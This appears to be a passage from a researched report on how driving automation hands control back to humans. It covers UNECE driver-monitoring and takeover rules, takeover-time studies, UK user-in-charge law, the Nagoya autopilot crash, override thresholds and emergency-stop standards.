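UNECE added a check for the opposite problem, a gaze that hardly moves. Drivers who are watching traffic normally look around, so a fixed stare may mean the driver's mind has wandered. If the system detects no change in the driver's gaze for a significant time (the manufacturer decides how long), it must issue an eyes-on request. This check is probably the closest the regulation comes to measuring attention, though a driver could daydream while looking around normally.

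When the car detects that it is approaching a limit beyond which the driver must hold the wheel, it must also ask her to do so at least five seconds beforehand. If it detects the limit later than that, an ordinary hands-on request is enough only if the car can keep helping with the steering after she takes hold of the wheel. Otherwise, it must tell her to take direct control.

The display must make clear whether hands-on requests are suspended, without actively encouraging the driver to let go of the wheel. UNECE accepts a picture of a steering wheel without hands, though a driver could reasonably take it as an invitation to let go.

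### Manoeuvres that the car starts itself

Attention matters more when a car can change lanes without the driver ordering it. A driver who orders a lane change already knows about it and has a reason to check her mirrors, but when the system initiates the change, she must first notice that the car is about to change lanes and then decide whether it is safe.

The 01 series allows such manoeuvres only on motorways, and only while the usual hands-on requests apply. The car may not begin one within seven seconds of issuing an eyes-on request, and it must give the driver enough time to reject it. The system must also have detected that the driver looked where the manoeuvre requires. This is better evidence of supervision than a general check that the driver's eyes are on the road, because a driver watching the lane ahead may not know about a motorcycle coming up alongside. But it shows only where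 the driver looked, and people sometimes fail to notice what they look at.

Countries adopted the 02 series, which goes further, in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Amendments to the regulation become binding if no country that applies it objects within six months of formal notification, as happened with the 01 series. On that timetable, the 02 series could not take effect before December 2026.

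| | Original version | 01 series | 02 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | In force since September 2024 | In force since September 2025 | Adopted in June 2026 |
| Hands-free driving | No provision | Motorways, up to 130 km/h | Motorways |
| Manoeuvres started by the car | No detailed rules | Motorways, with hands-on requests in operation | Motorways hands-free, and other roads with hands on the wheel |

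The table's descriptions of the 02 series come from ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), which opposes the change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) confirms that the amendments cover manoeuvres off motorways and during hands-free driving, and adds that they strengthen driver monitoring.

Another proposal would extend hands-free driving under the 01 series to "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting at which China's expert called the concept incompatible with China's road classification and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. France's expert noted that the concept was meant only for the 02 series. The working party amended the wider package of changes and sent it to a vote in November 2026. A GlobalAutoRegs summary of related amendments includes a further check on changes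 in the driver's gaze direction.

### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Several studies suggest that drivers pay less attention when assistance is on. Mütze cites Dunn and colleagues (2021), who found that drivers with experience of these systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted while using them as when driving manually. The system may not be responsible for the whole difference, because drivers may switch it on mainly in easy traffic, when they would be more inclined to pick up a phone anyway. Complacency could explain another finding he cites, from Reagan and colleagues (2021), that drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used the assistance.

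These findings make a good case that drivers need monitoring, but they do not show how well monitoring works. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar drivers with and without a given set of warnings, and follow them long enough to see whether they learned to respond to the prompts, ignore them or get around them. A driver is still a poor supervisor if she looks up at every prompt and then returns to her phone, even though she has responded correctly each time.

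National delegations have asked for evidence of this kind. In January 2026 China's representative, whose country was writing its own driver-assistance standard, asked the UN working party whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier rules before amending them again. Norway's representative raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the one before. The working party's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety and the group would welcome data from all delegations, but neither chair said whether the earlier rules had been evaluated.

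Better data may come from cars already on the road. Under the 02 series, manufacturers must report safety-critical occurrences and periodic figures to approval authorities. The original version of the regulation defines such an occurrence as a collision that happens while the system is on and either causes an injury needing medical help or sets off an airbag or similar device. To judge from a crash how well the monitoring worked, investigators would also need to know where the driver was looking and which warnings the car had given. ETSC complains that the EU has no central agency to investigate these crashes, whereas manufacturers in the United States must report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls.

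### How strict monitoring should be

The main dispute over the timings is whether five seconds is too long. Before the vote on the original version, Mütze argued for a limit of 3.5 seconds, or preferably two. He cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. EU rules on distraction warnings already set a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, with up to 1.5 seconds more in exceptional situations. Regulation 171 simplified this to five seconds in every situation, which Mütze thinks turned an exception into the norm.

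The 2006 figure may not carry over exactly to a car that keeps its lane and distance by itself, because the car can handle some hazards that an inattentive manual driver would miss. But the driver is there to catch the hazards the car misses, and for those, watching the road matters at least as much as it does in manual driving. Mütze's case is therefore strong at motorway speeds. The 01 series reflects it only in part, because the 3.5-second limit applies to hands-free driving at 130 km/h, while a driver holding the wheel at that speed still has five seconds. Holding the wheel does not help her see a hazard, although it saves time once she has seen it.

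A shorter limit would also trigger more warnings for glances that would have ended harmlessly. Drivers who get many needless warnings may start to ignore them, look for ways to defeat the sensor or stop using the system. The regulation already avoids some needless warnings by delaying the hands-on request when the driver is watching the road. Adjusting the limit to the danger seems better than shortening it everywhere, although speed alone is a crude measure of danger. Mütze criticises the EU distraction rules for allowing six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, which are typical of streets where people cycle and children play.

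A camera that watches a driver's face also raises a privacy objection, because it could record who she is and what she does in her car. In principle, a system can judge her gaze from the current image and then discard it. UNECE requires manufacturers to explain "privacy management" in the free information they give drivers, but this does not itself limit what they collect. One provision of the 01 series gives manufacturers a small incentive to identify people. In cars that can start manoeuvres themselves, the driver must confirm every month that she has read and understood the instructions, but the interval may be three months if the car can tell its users apart.

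ETSC's broader objection is that monitoring can give false reassurance. It argues that a driver looking towards the road may not be mentally ready to act, and that people become less attentive as a system becomes more capable. Better monitoring could then make matters worse if regulators treat it as sufficient reason to hand more of the driving to the car. Norway's representative welcomed the 02 series' improvements to monitoring, but worried that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to an ADS.

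Defenders of monitoring can reply that an imperfect check is better than none, and the Tempe crash supports this. A working camera held to the UN timings would have prompted the operator whenever she looked down at her phone for five seconds. This is a good reason to put monitoring in cars that already need supervision, but a weaker reason to let those cars do more, because a driver can pass every sensor check and still be unprepared when the system makes a mistake.

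## How control passes back to a human

The fallback user of a Level 3 car may be watching a film when she needs to take over, so the car has to interrupt her, give her time to work out what is happening and check that she has taken over. It also has to do something reasonably safe if she never responds.

UNECE sets detailed rules for returning control to the driver in Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping on motorways and similar roads. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, and drivers' slower responses matter more at that speed.

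### What makes the car ask

Some reasons for a takeover request are known when the trip starts, such as the driver's motorway exit. The car detects others on the way, including roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings. The driver's behaviour can also prompt a request.

| Reason | When the car must make the request |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as a motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds |
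| An unplanned event, such as a load that has fallen from a truck | On detecting it |
| A failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detecting it |
| The driver leaves her seat or unbuckles her belt | After more than one second out of the seat, or when the belt comes undone |
| The driver seems unable to take over | After 15 seconds of warnings at most |
| The driver presses a pedal or uses the indicator, beyond a threshold that filters out accidental touches | On that input |

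The system counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. If the driver nods off, up to 30 seconds can pass before the system starts to warn them, another 15 before it asks them to take over, and at least ten more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in that time. Because the system is driving throughout, this delay is less alarming than it would be in a Level 2 car.

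For a planned event, one can work out the latest moment for the request. At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second. It normally has to give the driver at least ten seconds, in which it travels 361 metres. UNECE wants the braking that follows to be no harder than 4 m/s², apart from very short bursts, so the stopping distance is:

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down while it waits.

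An unplanned event can leave far less time. At 130 km/h the system needs a forward detection range of only 150 metres, which the car covers in about four seconds. If a broken-down truck is blocking the lane, the car may reach it before the driver has looked up from her film. UNECE therefore requires the system to stop behind the truck by itself, which it can do within 150 metres by braking at 5 m/s². The ten seconds are for handing over the driving while the car can still manage the situation, and the driver is not expected to use them to prevent a crash.

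### The request and the response

While the system is driving, the car displays a symbol, such as a steering wheel marked "AUTO", and a more prominent signal near the driver's line of sight, which can be a light in the wheel rim. When the request to take over begins, that signal changes, for example by flashing or changing colour, and the car shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel. It must also use sound, vibration or both. A film playing on the car's screen stops automatically, but one on the driver's phone keeps playing.

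The request must escalate within four seconds. From then on, unless the car is stationary, it must include a signal the driver can feel, such as a brief jolt of the brakes. Meanwhile the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not normally stop unless the traffic requires it.

The driver can end the request by pressing the button that switches the system off, or by steering, braking or accelerating with her hands on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also ends the request, but only if the system confirms that she is attentive, for instance by checking that she is looking mainly at the road ahead.

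Confirmation is the weakest step. To show that the system is off, the car only has to remove the "active" symbol or the instruction to take over, and make a sound if the request didn't include one. After many handovers, the only sign that the driver is now in control may be that the symbol or instruction has disappeared. Airline pilots get more than this when they disconnect the autopilot. A driver who has just pressed the button hardly needs confirmation, but one who took hold of the wheel to get ready and glanced at the road may have completed the handover before she meant to.

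UNECE removes one source of mode confusion by forbidding the car to switch automatically from Level 3 to driver assistance. Otherwise, a driver who felt the wheel still turning could assume the system was still responsible. The car may keep giving some corrective steering help, which fades as the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking stays on.

### If nobody responds

If the driver does nothing after a takeover request, the car waits at least ten seconds before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre, until the car stops.

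As an exception, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. UNECE accepts that the system may then be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, but the system must still aim to let the driver take over safely. The driver has the least time in these handovers, and the car is hardest to control.

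During the manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and heads for the safest stopping place it can reach. A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, though it normally waits at least three seconds before starting the lane change. If changing lanes would be too dangerous, the car stops where it is, which may be in a lane of moving traffic. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until she restarts the engine.

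### How long drivers take

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, well within UNECE's ten. But the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 seconds to almost 20, and some drivers in each condition took longer than its average.

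The researchers found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request included sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes, which are the activities that make Level 3 attractive. When the average time was longer, times also tended to vary more, so the slowest drivers fell further behind the average.

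In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at about 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between roughly 2 and 26 seconds. Some of the slower ones may have taken longer because they had the time, which is sensible and perhaps safer than grabbing the wheel. Still, a system designed around the average time would give most of the slower drivers too little time.

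Takeover time usually ends at the driver's first measurable action, such as touching the wheel, steering or braking. It measures reaction and gives little indication of how well she drives afterwards. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured drivers' steering and gaze in a simulator after automation switched off, either at regular intervals or after drivers had been looking away from the road. Their gaze was steadier when the change was predictable, but in both conditions they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

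Drivers can react quickly and still take over poorly. In *Take Over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. A manufacturer could therefore shorten average takeover time by making its takeover requests more alarming, without making anyone safer.

The table compares these findings with the UN rules for a car that holds 130 km/h until it brakes. The experiments used other speeds and situations, so the comparison is only rough.

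| Seconds after the request | Distance travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 98 m | An average driver in the meta-analysis has responded |
| 4 | 144 m | The request must have escalated by now |
| 10 | 361 m | The car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre |
| 19 | 524 m | The car has stopped, if it began braking at ten seconds and at 4 m/s² |
| 26 | No further | The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study responds |
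| 35 to 40 | 1.3 to 1.4 km, if the driver took over early and kept her speed | Steering has stabilised, going by Merat and colleagues' results |

The ten-second rule gives drivers generous time to react, but not enough to recover their normal control of the car. The slowest driver would look up to find her car already stopped on a motorway. The average driver would take over before then, but may steer less steadily for the next half minute than someone who had been driving all along.

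Simulators may exaggerate the problem or understate it. Participants cannot get hurt, so they may respond less urgently than they would on a real road. But they also know that researchers are watching and can guess that a takeover is coming, while a commuter who has made many uneventful trips has no such reason to expect one.

### The new regulation for automated driving

UNECE wrote Regulation 157 for one kind of feature. UN Regulation No. 185 covers automated driving systems more generally, in cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Countries adopted it at a UN session in June 2026. According to a notice dated 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

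The drafting group's Japanese co-chair told the UN session in March that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on how the manufacturer manages safety, on monitoring once vehicles are in use, and on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe (reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January draft requires the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

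The drafters distinguish ADSF-1 features, which have a fallback user as Level 3 systems do, from ADSF-2 features, which do not. For example, under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, an ADSF-1 car that detects a police officer's instruction may hand control to its fallback user, who can then do what the officer asks. The manufacturer of an ADSF-2 car needs another strategy, which could include help from a remote worker or letting the officer drive the car.

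#### Checking that the user is ready

The new regulation's conditions for handing over control include a test of where the user is looking. An early version of the final draft referred to gaze directed at "a" driving-task-relevant area. ETSC, the Netherlands, the UK and Canada proposed changing "a" to "the", and the drafting group accepted. The accompanying guidance divides this area into zones (the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display). Depending on the feature and the situation, the user may need to have looked at only one zone or at several.

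That flexibility works better than a single rule. A driver resuming control in a slow queue mainly needs to see the car in front, but one who must change lanes straight afterwards also needs to check her mirrors. The drawback is that the list includes the instrument display, which Regulation 171 excludes for Level 2 cars. The driver does need to read the display during a handover, but if she has looked only there, she hasn't seen the traffic. Much therefore depends on manufacturers requiring drivers to look at more than one zone when it matters, and on approval authorities checking that manufacturers do so.

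#### Preventing mode confusion

A driver can miss or misunderstand a takeover request, so ETSC, the Netherlands and the UK proposed guidance that the car should continuously present the information a user needs to take over, for example through ambient lighting, warning lamps or a change in the dashboard's colour. Someone who looks up halfway through a handover could then see that they need to take over, even if they missed the start of the request.

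A harder problem is whether an automated driving system may hand over to driver assistance instead of to fully manual driving. Regulation 157 forbids the car to do this automatically. In December 2025 Germany and the UK proposed permitting it in the new rules, and in May 2026 the drafting group still listed such transitions as needing more work.

Merat and colleagues' results suggest a reason to allow a full assistance mode after a takeover. If people steer unsteadily for half a minute after taking over, a car that keeps helping with the steering during that time could prevent some of them from drifting out of their lane. But it would also invite the confusion between Level 2 and Level 3 that the ban prevents, especially if the assistance were hands-free. A time-limited steering aid that fades, as Regulation 157 already allows, seems a better compromise, since even a driver who notices nothing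 else will feel the steering take more effort.

#### The mitigated risk condition

Regulation 157 uses the term "minimal risk manoeuvre", while the new regulation is built around a "mitigated risk condition", the safer state in which the vehicle ends up. In May 2026 the drafters replaced the older term with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the annexes. The newer wording is more accurate, because a car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night is safer than one moving with nobody in control but still faces more than minimal risk.

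An ADSF-2 feature has to reach this state without human help. With an ADSF-1 feature, the human might take over on the way. The drafters have not settled how far the two should differ, and they left out a proposed explanation of the subject because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they had not fully explored the differences. The omission matters to buyers because it leaves open whether having a fallback user allows a manufacturer to build a car that is less able to stay safe on its own.

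#### Testing the slow responders

The draft guidance asks manufacturers to test with people whose behaviour and skills resemble those of the expected users, not only with engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants. In a separate passage on testing the fallback response, however, the drafters removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

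A little arithmetic shows why those numbers matter. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, then a common rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, at:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If 30 test drivers all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in ten. To show that it is below one in a thousand, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 handovers without a failure. Few laboratories run experiments that large, so the rarest failures will probably appear only after cars are on sale. The regulation's monitoring of vehicles in use will have to detect many of the failures that tests miss.

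Manufacturers will have to start without the final guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date for the guidance, about two months after the regulation should take effect. The guidance will explain the requirements without adding new ones. GlobalAutoRegs also reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments to the regulation, with final drafts by January 2029.

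A matching text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States that do not use the UN's approval system. Adopting it does not change American law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in that agreement is expected to begin its own process for incorporating all or part of the text, and must explain why in writing if it decides it cannot.

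### Whether Level 3 handover can be made safe

Supporters of Level 3 can point out that it no longer requires humans to supervise, a role for which ETSC calls them "notoriously ill-suited". If the car handles sudden hazards and clearly asks the user to take over, with several seconds to respond, a lapse of attention is no longer dangerous in itself.

Opponents argue that people who have stopped watching the road are poorly placed to take over. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, said in 2017 that the company had given up on a feature that relied on handovers after testing it about four years earlier. Employees using it had napped, put on make-up and looked at their phones at motorway speeds, and he thought they had lost the awareness they needed to resume driving. Waymo chose instead to build cars that need no fallback user. Those employees were supposed to be watching the road, so the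 tests are stronger evidence against a hands-free Level 2 feature than against Level 3. But they also show how far people disengage when a car drives well, and manufacturers allow Level 3 drivers to disengage.

The two sides disagree more about how much the car can do without the driver than about how people behave. A driver who is slow to take over would face only some delay and embarrassment if the car could always reach a safe stopping place, but someone may die if it sometimes has to stop in a live lane. If one handover request in a thousand went unanswered, a fleet that made a million requests a year would make a thousand stops without the driver's help, and the danger of those stops would depend almost entirely on where they happened.

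Speed matters more here than reaction time. At Drive Pilot's American limit of 40 mph, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 40 metres to stop, and in heavy traffic the drivers behind are already going slowly. At 130 km/h it needs 163 metres, and a driver coming up behind at the same speed has to notice that the car ahead is stopping for no visible reason. The experiments give fairly good support for Level 3 in a traffic jam. They support it on fast motorways only if the car can nearly always get itself out of the traffic and avoids handing over just when the driving becomes difficult. Heavy rain, for example, is an obvious reason for a takeover request, but it also makes half a minute of unsteady steering more dangerous.

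### Why Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot

The limits that made Drive Pilot's handover relatively safe also made the system hard to sell. It reached American customers in 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, they had to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year for a feature that covered certain motorways in California and Nevada. Mercedes later raised the top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, but S&P Global reports that the system still worked only in certain conditions and places.

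In January 2026 it emerged that the revised S-Class would not have Drive Pilot, reportedly for commercial reasons. EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, lists high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. According to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), Drive Pilot's Level 2 replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, does not need lidar, the expensive laser sensor that Drive Pilot relied on. Mercedes charges American buyers of the smaller CLA $3,950 for three years of MB.Drive Assist Pro, a little over half the price of a Drive Pilot subscription for the same period.

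Other manufacturers gave similar explanations. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 because of the cost, the difficulty of validating it and a lack of customer interest.

None of these companies said that drivers had failed to take over, so the withdrawals are weak evidence in the safety dispute. But the handovers may have hurt sales. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the things that disappointed customers. A driver watching a film, for example, would have it stop whenever traffic cleared. A system that works at higher speeds would interrupt drivers less often. Mercedes is developing a successor that would run at up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto. This would make Level 3 more useful, but handovers would then happen at the speeds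 where they are most difficult.

### Who is responsible during the transition

A driver who may watch a film also needs to know when she legally becomes the driver again. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses this by creating the role of user-in-charge, a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027.

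While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities take the matter up with the company responsible for the feature. She keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. After a takeover request, her immunity lasts until she takes control or the transition period runs out, whichever comes first, and the car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime.

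If she has done nothing by the end of the period, the law treats her as the driver. The car must still deal safely with her failure to respond, but she can no longer rely on the immunity if, for example, it stops somewhere dangerous. This gives her a strong reason to respond, but it is little help if she has fallen ill, although she could presumably still use the ordinary defences in criminal law. Victims are compensated separately under an earlier Act of 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay first if the car caused the accident while driving itself.

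Under the rule, responsibility passes to the user-in-charge at a clear moment, but people recover their driving ability gradually. A user-in-charge who takes the wheel after three seconds becomes responsible at once, with perhaps seven seconds of immunity unused and her steering still unsteady. If she then drifts into the next lane, a court will have to decide how well a careful and competent driver would have steered just after watching a film. She would have been legally safer, and possibly a better driver, if she had spent those seven seconds looking around before taking over.

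## How a human overrides or stops the machine, and how the change is recorded

The moment a driver becomes responsible usually depends on a physical action, such as turning the wheel, braking or pressing a button. The car's software has to classify that action as help, a correction or a full takeover. The same problem arises with pilots and factory workers.

| Action | Example | What the machine does next | What can go wrong |
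|---|---|---|---|
| Adding input while the system stays on | A pilot holds the thrust levers back against the autothrottle | It keeps pursuing its own target | The person and the machine work against each other |
| Overriding one function | A driver brakes harder than the assistance system | It gives up speed control but may keep steering | The driver thinks everything is off, or expects speed control to return |
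| Switching the system off | A pilot presses the disconnect button | It stops controlling the aircraft and leaves the controls where they were | The controls are in a dangerous position, or the pilot is not ready |
| Emergency stop | A worker hits a red button | It comes to a stop and stays stopped until someone resets it | Stopping causes harm of its own |

The first two are easy to confuse with switching off. UNECE defines an override in a Level 3 car as driver input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control "while the system is still active". A person who has overridden a system may therefore still share control with it.

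As an Air France Boeing 747 was landing in Tahiti in September 1993, its autothrottle began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and continued the landing. This overrode the autothrottle only while he held the levers, and when one slipped from his hand, it moved to full forward thrust. With other engines in reverse, the aircraft veered off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, and four people had minor injuries.

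### China Airlines Flight 140

Seven months later, on 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed after a similar conflict on its approach to Nagoya in Japan. The first officer was flying by hand at about 1,000 feet when he triggered the go-around lever by mistake. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode, but reducing thrust did not cancel it. The first officer then engaged the autopilot, which began to fly a go-around while he was still trying to land.

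An A300 has two surfaces for raising and lowering its nose. The pilot's control column moves the elevator, a hinged section at the back of the tail. The autopilot can also tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the much larger surface in front of it. As the first officer pushed the column forward to descend, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to climb.

In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (1994) used the flight recorders to reconstruct the conflict between the first officer and the autopilot. The stabiliser moved for 18 seconds until it reached its limit, and the autopilot stayed engaged for another 12. For much of that time, the first officer seemed to be overpowering the autopilot, because the aircraft was descending towards the correct path. The switches on the control column that normally adjust the stabiliser did nothing in this mode. They also make a sound when a pilot uses them, but the autopilot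 moved the stabiliser almost silently.

Disconnecting the autopilot did not solve the problem, because the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had left it. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which pushes the nose up on an aircraft with engines under its wings. The captain took over at about 500 feet and found that pushing the column fully forward was not enough. He decided to go around after all, which added more thrust. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

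In most modes, a push of 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the column would have disconnected the A300's autopilot, but in the landing and go-around modes no amount of force would. According to the manual, pilots could override the elevator to protect themselves against abnormal autopilot behaviour. The manual included a warning that the stabiliser would then move the opposite way. The designers assumed that no crew would keep pushing for long.

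The FAA describes three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which crews did the same. In the last, near Moscow, the autopilot disconnected and left the stabiliser in an extreme position, but the crew thought the autopilot was still engaged. The aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees and went through four cycles of climbing and stalling before the crew regained control.

Airbus had offered a modification in June 1993 that would have let pilots disconnect the autopilot with a 15-kilogram push in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", so China Airlines put it off until the flight control computers next needed repair. Japan's investigators faulted Airbus's design and the airline's pilots and training, according to FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport*.

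The French authorities made a modification compulsory in August 1994, and the FAA followed in November, giving operators 60 days to comply. Between the two orders, the NTSB objected that Airbus's version still would not disconnect the autopilot below 400 feet. An aircraft descending at a typical 700 feet a minute takes about 34 seconds to land from that height, and on Flight 140 the stabiliser took only 18 seconds to reach its limit. The NTSB also noted that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways at any height. Some compared the elevator positions commanded by the pilot and the autopilot, which detects the conflict directly instead of relying only on how hard the pilot pushes.

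### How hard a person must push

An override threshold is the force a person must apply to a control to override the machine. If it is too low, a pilot could disconnect the autopilot by knocking the column as she climbs into her seat, and if it is too high, she could spend half a minute struggling against the autopilot, as the first officer did at Nagoya.

Under the FAA's guidance, which SKYbrary reproduces, the force needed to disconnect the autopilot can vary by aircraft. The guidance notes that 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) has counted as a significant force on some types, and it accepts higher thresholds for certain approaches, landings and go-arounds. Airbus had a reason to make its autopilot harder to disconnect near the ground, because an accidental disconnection there leaves a crew little time to react. The more serious mistake was letting the autopilot keep moving the stabiliser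 against the pilot.

With a threshold, a pilot can also apply a deliberate force that is too weak to disconnect the autopilot. The guidance says that automatic trim, the function that moved the stabiliser at Nagoya, should not run against a pilot who is pushing this way if a later disconnection would upset the aircraft. If no amount of force disconnects the autopilot, the aircraft must also stay safe when the pilot suddenly lets go.

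The US rule changed in 2006. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reported that the new requirements applied to future designs and brought the FAA closer to European practice. Under the current text in the eCFR, an autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. The rule also requires a quick disconnect control for the autopilot on both control wheels and one for the autothrottle on the thrust levers. The guidance adds that a pilot should be able to find the autopilot disconnect without looking and press it without changing grip.

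An easy disconnect control works only if the crew knows that the automation is opposing them. The FAA's guidance therefore calls for an alert when the aircraft is so far out of balance that disconnecting could require exceptional skill, a principle it calls "bark before bite". At Nagoya, such an alert would have been useful while the stabiliser was still moving. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX later fought another system they did not understand, the MCAS software, which also moved the stabiliser.

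Cars need thresholds for the same reason. Regulation 157 requires the steering threshold to combine force with duration, which helps to distinguish a knee bumping the wheel from a hand turning it. The threshold must also account for whether the driver is attentive. Force alone is a poor guide to what a driver wants, because someone reaching across the car for a bottle might pull on the wheel as hard as someone avoiding a crash.

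### When the car may resist the driver

The introduction to Regulation 157 states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules let the system reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. For example, if a driver wakes suddenly and steers towards a truck in the next lane, the car may limit or block the steering.

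UNECE defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid. This limits when the car may resist the driver, since it may not do so merely because its software has planned a different route. But the car can judge the risk only from what its sensors detect. If they falsely detect a truck, the car could resist a driver who is swerving to avoid a real pedestrian. Letting the car resist is safer when the driver has been looking away than when she has been watching the road, and the car's monitoring provides some evidence of which she was doing.

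The group drafting Regulation 185 also worked on this question. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists separate proposals on suppressing controls and on the state the controls should be in. The case for suppression is stronger in a vehicle with no fallback user, because a child who grabs the wheel is not taking over the driving.

### Why cutting the power is not always safe

The emergency stop button comes from factory machinery. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for this function, the button must work at all times and take priority over the machine's other functions. Releasing it must not restart the machine. The standard treats the button as a supplement to guards and other protection, because a worker may not reach it before the machine injures her.

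A second standard, IEC 60204-1, classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop uses the power to slow the machine under control, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. ISO 13850 allows either for an emergency stop, and the designer must choose between them based on the risks. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped, so it cannot serve as an emergency stop.

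A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is simpler and depends less on the control system working properly. It suits a machine that stops quickly without power. For other machines, cutting power immediately can be dangerous. A heavy saw blade that relies on a powered brake may spin for a long time, and an electromagnet drops whatever it is lifting. The EU AI Act also takes account of the state in which a system stops, requiring that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state.

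A moving car is a clear case for a controlled stop. If a car travelling at 50 km/h lost drive power but did not brake, and friction and air resistance slowed it at 0.2 m/s², it would roll for more than a minute and cover almost 500 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop it in 24 metres. Cutting all electrical power could be worse than cutting drive power alone, because a driverless car needs its sensors, computers and steering to avoid hitting something while it slows.

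The minimal risk manoeuvre therefore resembles a category 1 stop until the car is stationary, but the car still needs power afterwards for its hazard lights, its doors and any link to a remote worker. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that drive themselves without a fallback user, limits the braking to 4 m/s² where possible and requires the vehicle to stop in the safest place it can. Its equivalent of the rule against restarting is that the vehicle may move off only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the reason for the stop has gone.

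### Stop requests in a robotaxi

A passenger in a driverless taxi has no brake pedal, but the EU regulation requires a way for her to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the car's system selects where to stop. This is better than stopping at once if the car is in a tunnel or on a level crossing, but less reassuring if there is smoke in the cabin, when she may care more about getting out quickly than about stopping in an ideal place.

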